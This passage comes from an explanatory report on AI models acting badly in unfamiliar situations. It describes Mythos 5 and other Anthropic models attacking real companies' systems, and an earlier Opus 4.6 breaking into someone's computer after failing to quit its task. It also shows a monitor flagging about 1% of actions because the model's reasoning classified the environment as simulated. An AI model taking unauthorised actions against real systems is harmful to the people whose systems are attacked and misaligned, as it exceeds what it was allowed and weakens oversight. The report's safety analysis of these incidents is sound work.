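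The other models responded differently to such changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real had little effect, while a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of further action from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But it usually continued in reruns from that point, so it may have stopped by chance in the incident.

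Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. None had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. It also can't reproduce the decisive feature of the incident, because a model that concludes the test environment is simulated is correct.

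Anthropic found no single cause in training. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when the evidence is unclear, because many training environments are simulations. If so, the assumption resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right, which caused no problems until the coin was moved.

### Forecasting from training, or training for caution

Developers can respond to such failures by learning how training choices affect later behaviour and using that knowledge to make better choices. *Follow the Gradient* investigates whether insecure-code examples change a model's weights in a similar direction to changes that would produce harmful answers. This comparison might help identify risky data. Traits learned in training can also spread in useful ways. In June 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as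 truthfulness and fairness, in realistic situations, improved results on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to predict a model's behavior. It had early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of training for the final Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4 for the released model.

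Those tasks are also part of the second response, which is to make systems cautious in unfamiliar situations. The KWIK learner did this by declining to answer, and an image classifier that drifts towards a constant answer can do it if that answer is to abstain. An agent in the middle of a long task needs a safe default and must also detect that the situation has changed. Reward-seeking makes this caution harder to train, because a model might learn to be cautious only where a grader seems likely to reward caution.

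A separate monitor can make up for some of an agent's lack of caution, but it can also make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A cautious agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the same session it broke into someone else's computer.
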